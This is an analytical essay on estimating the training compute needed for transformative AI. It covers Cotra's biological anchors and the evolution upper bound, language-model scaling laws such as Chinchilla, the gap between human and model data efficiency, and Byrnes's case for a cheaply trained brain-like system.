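Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training is far less efficient, and she doubts that researchers could close the gap by writing a learning rule by hand. They might instead use standard training to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, which is called *meta-learning*. Comparing how well two models learn requires giving each something to learn, so if the skill takes months to acquire, a single comparison takes months of experience. Evolution improved animals' ability to learn under the same constraint, with roughly one signal per generation.

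She illustrates this with a model that can master an unfamiliar video game in an hour. She assumes a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(Her printed formula has 10^11 instead of 3 × 10^9, but only the smaller number gives her answer.) At 2020 prices this would have cost $200 million, which she thinks is why nobody had done it.

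The horizon could also turn out to be short for several reasons. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes a model that practises only adding a good next sentence to a half-finished essay. By repeating that step, it might write whole essays without ever getting feedback on a whole essay. Human experts can also reward steps that they know tend to work out well, just as parents reward children for brushing their teeth. And a model may not need to be good at everything. OpenAI's *Dota 2* bot beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. It was mediocre at long-term strategy but made up for it with excellent fighting.

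*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) extends this idea and tentatively assumes that matching what the brain can do in one second would be enough, because a model could chain such steps into longer reasoning. The data requirement is very uncertain, and the essay puts it at anywhere from 10^12 to 10^26 data points.

A real training run would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer. Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

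### The size of the genome

The genome anchor uses the same formula and the same F, but sets the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes containing instructions for growing a large brain, rather than adjusting the brain's synapses one by one, and perhaps engineers could do something similar. The horizon has to be long, between 1 and 32 years, because a genome can be judged only over a lifetime. Even so, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, well below the long-horizon network's, because training so few parameters takes much less data.

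Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a system. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in her ordinary network. Designing a system like that would require a much better understanding of how a genome builds a brain.

Cotra also tests the anchor on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome's size set the amount of data needed, the video-game learner would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost two or three million dollars in 2020. Many researchers had tried to build systems that learn this way, and none had come close to succeeding. She finds the genome more useful as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

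### All of evolution

The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, which appeared roughly 600 million years ago. Cotra rounds this to 10^16 seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were tiny, so she models them on nematodes, microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons. She assumes that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

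10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Large brains add little to the total. By the same method, today's human population performs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for nearly all of history there were far fewer people or none.

The largest training runs of 2026 use around 10^27 FLOP, which equals less than two minutes of evolution at 10^25 FLOP/s. Two minutes of natural selection among worms would not produce anything that writes software, so modern training must get vastly more from each operation than natural selection did. Cotra argues that evolution was wasteful because populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, with no pressure to save computation, and because an animal's survival often had little to do with its intelligence. She still left the estimate at 10^41 FLOP, partly to make up for anything the count leaves out. Karnofsky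 calls the evolution analysis very conservative.

### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

Some forecasters treat 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling, reasoning that engineers could rerun evolution if everything else failed. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected the main objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The most serious is that the figure includes only the computation done by brains. The reviewer Jennifer Lin pointed out that a rerun would also need bodies for the animals and a world for them to live in.

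The compute that world requires depends almost entirely on how detailed it must be. Nuño Sempere, another critic, suggested comparing it to the video game *Minecraft* and to a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that the hardware for these, running for a billion years, could perform 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But the *Minecraft* figure is based on a computer that runs the game for one player, so it is a poor guide to the compute needed for a world with 10^21 inhabitants.

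A better test is to give the environment the same compute budget as the brains, 10^25 FLOP/s. That provides about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, enough for fairly detailed physics and graphics, but only 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. If every worm needed 10^11 FLOP/s of realistic surroundings, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. A blogger called Meandering Moose reached a much higher figure, 10^60 FLOP, by imagining a simulation of every atom in 10^10 people and multiplying by a million to cover the rest of nature. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is too low for a real molecular simulation, but nobody has shown that intelligence requires one.

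Ege Erdil tried to get around the problem with thermodynamics. However evolution worked, it can't have used more energy than the Earth received. Erdil starts with about 4 × 10^24 joules a year and applies Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, at the 3-kelvin temperature of deep space. This allows 10^47 erasures a year. He then makes four reductions:

- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because each FLOP takes many erasures
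- 10,000 to 100,000, because physical systems work far above the minimum energy
- 100 to 1,000, because most sunlight never drives anything relevant to evolution
- 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

What remains is about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body, on the grounds that the average joule of sunlight surely supported less computation than a joule used by a person. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These bounds are hard to reconcile with their stated method. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight over a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Their much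 lower figures must depend on further reductions that they don't explain in the text, so they are a weak reason to lower the upper bound.

The thermodynamic approach also has a gap, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A bound on what the Earth could have computed therefore isn't a bound on what it would take to simulate the Earth.

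A separate objection is that evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence. We could only find ourselves on a planet where it did, so we can infer little from its success here about how often it succeeds. If it usually fails, engineers might have to rerun it many times, which Erdil estimates could add as many as six orders of magnitude to the compute required. But he also gives an argument for adding nothing. In the model he uses, the unlikely steps of evolution should be hundreds of millions of years apart, while the abilities that set humans apart seem to have appeared within the last ten million years.

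So 10^41 FLOP isn't a true upper limit. But the objections matter much less if engineers would never need to copy evolution, and the comparison with modern training runs gives good reason to doubt that they would. Marius Hobbhahn, who later reviewed the report, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary search is so inefficient.

### The weights

| Anchor | How Cotra calculates it | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
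|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | same formula, with P = 7.5 × 10^8 and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | same formula, with P = 3 × 10^14 and H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | same formula, with P = 3 × 10^14 and H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
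| Evolution | worms × FLOP/s per worm × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor predicts | none | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgements. She starts from the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gives an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expects the tricks for shortening horizons to partly work. When the weights are added from the top of the table down, the halfway point falls within the medium-horizon anchor, so her middle estimate is around 10^34 FLOP.

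To turn this into dates, she projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend and how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed. These projections gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

### The 2022 revision and the forecasting tournament

In August 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The biggest change was in what she thought a transformative model had to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else.

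This also weakened her case for long horizons. Models can learn from the huge amounts of code programmers produce, and a model might speed up AI research a great deal without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. She added an anchor for a language model scaled to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second. With the central inputs used above, the formula gives about 6 × 10^30 FLOP for such a model. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated.

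Other forecasters were more sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) and the institute put the superforecasters' median predictions for chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, leaving her training requirements unchanged. The model then gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a 3% chance by 2030.

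By the following year, Epoch AI's data contradicted some of the tournament forecasts. Hadshar found this striking because the superforecasters had made their predictions two years after Cotra did, and for an earlier date.

### The anchors beside the models of 2026

Cotra's own forecast was also too slow, mostly because of a single input. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. She was close on spending and chip prices. But she expected better methods to make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had researched this input least. Combined with growth in the compute itself, these efficiency gains raised effective training compute 10.7-fold a year, compared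 with 3.6-fold in her model. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The anchors assume 2020 methods, so any comparison with 2026 has to account for this progress. The largest runs of late 2026 use around 10^27 FLOP. If methods have tripled in efficiency every year for six years, the same results would have taken 3^6, or about 700, times as much compute in 2020, which is roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP. That is above the lifetime median of 10^28 and about a fifteenth of the short-horizon median of 10^31. The medium-horizon median is more than 40,000 times the adjusted figure.

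The models trained with this compute often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have not made the world economy grow ten times faster, so nobody has yet trained a transformative model in Cotra's original sense, and we can't say which anchor is closest to the compute required. But some of her assumptions now look too cautious. She expected a transformative model to have 3 × 10^14 parameters. A run of 10^27 FLOP could train a dense model of that size on only about 6 × 10^11 tokens, twice as many as GPT-3 was trained on, so today's leading models are almost certainly much smaller.

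Alexander thinks the evidence rules out the short horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours, yet still aren't AGI. He expects the necessary horizon to be between hours and months. But he confuses the length of task a finished model can complete, which his figures measure, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each learning signal in training. Language models get most of their initial training from predicting the next token, with a horizon of about a second. If a model trained largely this way can do a day's work, short-horizon skills carry over to long tasks fairly well, as the short-horizon anchor assumes. The evidence is less clear than it would have been a few years ago, because developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model may work for a long time before it gets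 any feedback on whether it succeeded.

For the lifetime anchor, we can repeat Cotra's argument about what companies would already have done. They have now used the equivalent of 7 × 10^29 FLOP without producing a transformative model, which is evidence against more than half of that anchor's distribution. But they used nearly all of it on one family of methods. Nobody has built a system that learns the way a brain does, so this is little evidence about whether such a system could become transformative with 10^24 FLOP.

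The date of success would not establish which anchor is right either. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in early 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median around the end of 2034. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million, but compute would pass them only about seven years apart.

Later forecasting models have moved away from biology. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, and its default settings give a median date of 2036. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases the requirement in its 2026 model on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

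## What language-model scaling laws imply, and why people learn from less data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data and its training compute. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Scaling laws offer a way to estimate training compute without biology, but for a model the size of the brain they give about 10^30 FLOP, a million times the 10^24 FLOP of one human upbringing. The estimates differ because people learn from far less data than language models do, and researchers disagree about why.

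A language model's error is called its loss. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as training grows. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law:

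loss ∝ compute^-0.05

Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount. At a fixed size, making a model much deeper or wider changed the loss by only a few percent. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The researchers concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should use most of it to make the model larger, with about 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

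### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about three times as many parameters and train on about three times as many tokens.

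They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models and took the results of short runs from the middle of long ones, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

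Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text, because it costs less to run.

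Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The original fit put one exponent derived from these between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found such intervals implausibly narrow, but its corrected fit still supported increasing model size and training data about equally.

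### Each architecture has its own curve

These constants describe transformers. Kaplan's team also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. With the same text and passage length, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so their loss followed a different curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an experiment that trained both types again at a range of sizes. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every scale and improved more slowly with size.

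The data affects the curve too. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text from a series of increasingly simple generators, and the exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. So a scaling law holds for one kind of network, trained in one way on one kind of data, and we can't use it to work out how much compute a network that learns differently would need.

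### A brain-sized model at 20 tokens per parameter

Suppose a transformer has 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse on the lower estimate. The Chinchilla rule then gives:

- tokens: 20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15
- training compute: 6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^15) = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that training a model a tenth of this size takes 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens raises that to 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, which agrees with the estimate above. It is also close to what Cotra's formula gives for a brain-sized language model.

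In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by 200 million gives 5 × 10^15 FLOP for each token a person hears or reads, about eight times what the transformer uses per token. The transformer's total is higher only because it trains on ten million times as many tokens.

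The 10^30 figure depends heavily on the choice of scaling rule. Kaplan's team gave a formula for the least data needed to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. For 10^14 parameters, that minimum is far below the Chinchilla amount. A mixture-of-experts model with one parameter in 32 active would also take less compute, even if, as one extrapolation suggests, its best ratio is around 350 tokens per active parameter.

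| Learner with 10^14 parameters or synapses | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Chinchilla rule | 2 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Transformer, Kaplan's minimum data | 1.1 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer, 1 in 32 active | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Person | 2 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^15 | 10^24 |

Every version of the estimate for a transformer is still at least 20,000 times the human figure. But they all extrapolate a long way, since 10^14 parameters is about 6,000 times the size of the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments. The Chinchilla rule is also only a guide to dividing a compute budget between model size and data. It doesn't show that a model needs 10^30 FLOP to match a person, and a transformer trained on as much text as the rule implies would presumably predict text far better than any person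 can.

### How far a child's share of words goes

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests what current methods can learn from about as many words as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words and that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the two main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words and score their models mostly on grammar.

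Warstadt and colleagues reviewed more than 30 entries to the contest. On its tests, the winners, which used an architecture called LTG-BERT, beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried a curriculum, giving the model simple text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help. A network can apparently learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. The contest is much weaker evidence about knowledge and reasoning, where the largest models have their main advantage.

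### What evolution could have supplied

Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so that a newborn starts far ahead of a network with random parameters. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold so much learning. The genome holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, and 1–2% of it codes for proteins. (Patel's figure is 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each DNA letter, though two bits are enough.) The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Even if the entire genome described the brain's wiring, it would provide only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

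That rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model's parameters, but people could still inherit a good learning rule, a helpful wiring plan or a set of built-in rewards, all of which could be compact. Patel thinks evolution's main contribution was of this kind. Curiosity is a plausible example. DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari video games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring anything. However, Agent57 needed far more practice than a person does.

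A useful starting point may not need to contain facts about the world. In 2026 researchers trained a small transformer on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each produced by a different random rule, before training it on ordinary text. It then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random parameters. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on ten times as much web text. This supports the idea that a small inheritance can help with everything learned later, but the measured benefit is tiny compared with a gap of 10,000 times or more.

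### People as very large, barely trained models

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, suggested a different explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. By the Chinchilla rule, a human-sized brain should get many millions of years of education. At Patel's rate of listening and reading, 2 × 10^15 tokens would take about 180 million years. Animals can't spend that long learning because they may die first. If an animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand survives a 30-month childhood. The chance of surviving childhood therefore falls exponentially with its length, while the cost of a training run grows roughly in proportion to its length. Shulman concludes that animals are badly undertrained for the size of their brains. He also thinks brains learn more efficiently than current models, so he doesn't attribute the whole gap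 to size.

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel estimates that an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with only about a tenth of the data, and the loss formula gives a similar figure. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. With β = 0.28, the amount of data can then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or between 8 and 9.

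But this applies to a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and many current models are much smaller relative to their data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. For such a model, the same formula gives a saving of about 200 times, because more of the loss comes from the model's small size. Patel compares a person's 200 million tokens with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model, which is at least 50,000 times as many. His conclusion therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin than he suggests.

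Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay questioned whether loss is the right measure. People are bad at guessing the next token, so a model that matches a person's abilities may have a much lower loss than the person. Another commenter pointed out that a small improvement in loss might make a model much faster at picking up new tasks. Both points weaken the calculation. There is also no data to support the formula anywhere near the human case, in which 10^14 synapses learn from 2 × 10^8 tokens. That is one ten-millionth as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

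Kim's team ran experiments in that direction. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as a person takes in by adulthood, and as much compute as they liked. The usual methods soon ran into overfitting. Repeating the text too often made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was to increase weight decay, which keeps pulling every parameter towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. After that, larger models were always better:

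L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

The exponent is three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so changing the training method can change the curve even with the same architecture. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The team estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination. They then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight models, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test on mathematical text, repeating 4 billion tokens and averaging several models beat a standard run on the full 73 billion.

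Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes over the 200 million tokens took about 1,100 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models, each infinitely large.

A public contest, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), has since gone further. In March 2026 it reported that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. Later work raised the saving from tenfold to about thirteenfold. Another approach is to generate more data. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, and got up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. These are large gains for about a year of work, but they are still far below the factor of 50,000.

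### Gwern's proposal for oversized networks

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks researchers have stopped far too early. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he labels speculative, he proposes training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words. He would make the text as varied as possible, and repeatedly raise the learning rate very high and lower it again.

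Branwen's reasoning starts from an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic first memorises its practice problems, getting them all right while failing on new ones. If training continues long enough, with weight decay making memorisation harder, the network may learn a general procedure and begin to solve the new problems too. Branwen suggests that ordinary language models memorise because they are trained on so much text. A high learning rate would keep pushing the network out of such solutions, and an enormous number of parameters would give it room to find better ones. He thinks this could also explain why people forget so much and yet generalise so well.

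If Branwen's proposal worked, the compute could be surprisingly low. One pass over 10^8 tokens with 10^14 parameters takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so 16 passes would take about 10^24, the same as a human upbringing. Grokking usually takes far more than 16 passes, even on toy problems, and nobody has shown that it happens across a whole language. Branwen suggests a test on arithmetic that would take less compute. Researchers would hold back the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether any training schedule makes performance on them improve faster with scale. Results from Kim's team and the Slowrun contest fit the idea that larger networks and stronger restraints on memorising reduce the data needed, but neither has found the sudden jump in generalisation that his proposal depends on.

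### Counting everything a learner has seen

Some of the gap may come from unfair comparisons. A teenager can learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours, but only after about 16 years of learning about roads, objects and other people.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much such experience matters in a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. In a smaller version of the game, a learning program with no prior knowledge of the objects did about as well with most of the disguises as without them.

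Trained language models also learn quickly when they can build on their earlier training. They can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Patel thinks this leaves a lot unexplained, because developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a programming language. But developers' spending doesn't show the least data a model could learn from, because they buy examples as long as the extra reliability is worth the money.

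The comparison between children and language models also depends on whether it includes what a child sees. The optic nerve from each eye has about a million fibres, which carry around 10 bits a second each. If the second eye adds 20% more information, a child receives about 2.4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes by about age 12, after 2 × 10^8 waking seconds. A language model's training set of 4 × 10^13 tokens holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits at 4 bits per token. By that measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

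Branwen points out that most of those bits are highly repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Patel and Byrnes both raise the stronger objection that people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and they too develop full general intelligence. So the volume of sights and sounds is unlikely to explain how people learn from so little text.

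### Whether the brain learns in a different way

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something the brain has, and in a 2026 exchange he gave a version of the driving example that accounts for prior experience. He argues that no known general learning program could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of practice in a car. If one could, he says, a company would surely have used it, because it would be much easier than what the makers of self-driving cars do.

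His opponent in that exchange doubted that it would be easier. The computer in a Tesla has about 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than that, so a program that learned like a person might be too large for the car. The opponent gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment, so Byrnes's argument depends on what companies haven't done, and they may have had other reasons for not doing it.

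The biological evidence that the brain uses a better learning rule is mixed. Researchers have proposed many rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, every one has done worse than the standard method of working backwards from the error, or at best about as well. Still, nobody knows which rule the brain uses. Besides the learning rule, Byrnes also considers the fact that people learn continually and plan with an internal model of the world.

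Programs that plan in this way can already learn some games from very little play. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond to each move, uses those predictions to try out moves, and goes back over old games as its predictions improve. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human score, and it beat people on 15 of them. It failed badly where rewards were rare and a player needed to explore, scoring about 100 points in *Private Eye*, where a person scores roughly 70,000. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft*, which takes thousands of actions in a row, from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It did better than earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data.

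Byrnes objects to leaving out imagined practice when counting how much practice a learner needs. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself to master board games. Even if a later program needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the other 39,999,900. A person who replays a chess game in their head also uses time they could have spent taking in something new.

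For training compute his objection is clearly right, because an imagined game uses operations too. The human figure of 10^24 FLOP already includes any imagining and replaying, since it covers all the brain's activity over 32 years. If that figure is about right, the brain uses only eight times as much compute per token as the brain-sized transformer, yet learns from ten million times fewer tokens. Kim's team used about 1,100 times the usual compute on their text, and expected to reduce the data needed by only a factor of five, even in the limit. So the kind of extra processing researchers now know how to do would not be enough to explain how people learn from so little data. The brain's speed is uncertain, but even the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would raise its compute per token to only about 800 times the transformer's.

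## The argument that a brain-like system would need very little training compute

Steven Byrnes thinks people can learn from so little data because the brain uses a method nobody has found yet, and that this method would take very little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a brain-like system, meaning one built on the brain's learning principles, could go from random initialisation to human-level ability with a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He takes GPT-4's total to be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his prediction is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is ten times GPT-2's training compute and a fifth of AlphaStar's. At the rental price used earlier, that would cost about $28,000.

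In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes listed assumptions that he only partly believed and worked out what would follow from them. He concluded that training would "plausibly" cost less than $10 million, by which he meant a probability of more than about 25%. By 2025 his own best guess was that one gaming graphics chip would be enough both to train the system and to run it.

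### From the cortex to a gaming chip

The argument has four premises:

1. The cortex is a largely uniform learning system that starts from random settings, and it is the main source of human intelligence.
2. Its learning algorithm is compact, but nobody has discovered it.
3. The scaling laws of language models don't apply to that algorithm.
4. The brain performs at most about 10^14 FLOP/s.

If all four are true, engineers who learned the algorithm could train a human-level system with roughly the computation of one upbringing, or less.

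To support the first premise, Byrnes points out that the cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Humans used the same basic brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with surviving on the African savannah. Evolution also had little time to add complicated new machinery after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

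The algorithm has to be compact because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. Yet neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and these theories have produced only toy programs. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that does what the cortex does, and since no such program exists, no one has found the theory yet.

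Jacob Cannell doesn't think it is missing. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he cites studies that found similar activity in language models and in the brain's language areas, and infers that the two do mostly the same computations. Byrnes replies by imagining that the visual cortex is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, but that scientists have invented only plainer networks, which learn each part of the image separately. The scientists would find similar features in the cortex and in their networks, and might conclude that the cortex was a plain network too. Only a few oddities, such as the plain network's need for far more data, would hint that they were wrong.

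This is a good reason not to treat the resemblance as proof, but it isn't evidence that the brain does something different. In a related objection to Byrnes, a commenter on the 2025 essay argues that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. However, developers train all these designs on similar text and in similar ways, so their similar results are weak evidence about a system that learns differently.

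For the third premise, Byrnes cites the finding by Kaplan's team that LSTMs and transformers follow different curves. This shows that a new algorithm could have its own scaling law, but not that it would be more favourable. The low estimate therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, the brain's speed. Byrnes says his guess rests "largely on lots of opinions" about what the brain is computing. He prefers not to discuss some of the neuroscience behind it, so readers can't check all of his reasoning.

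### The dispute over Cotra's factor of 1,000

Ajeya Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the same idea. She took 10^24 FLOP for one upbringing, multiplied it by an inefficiency factor of 1,000, and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. Byrnes quotes her reasons in his 2021 essay and disagrees with nearly all of them.

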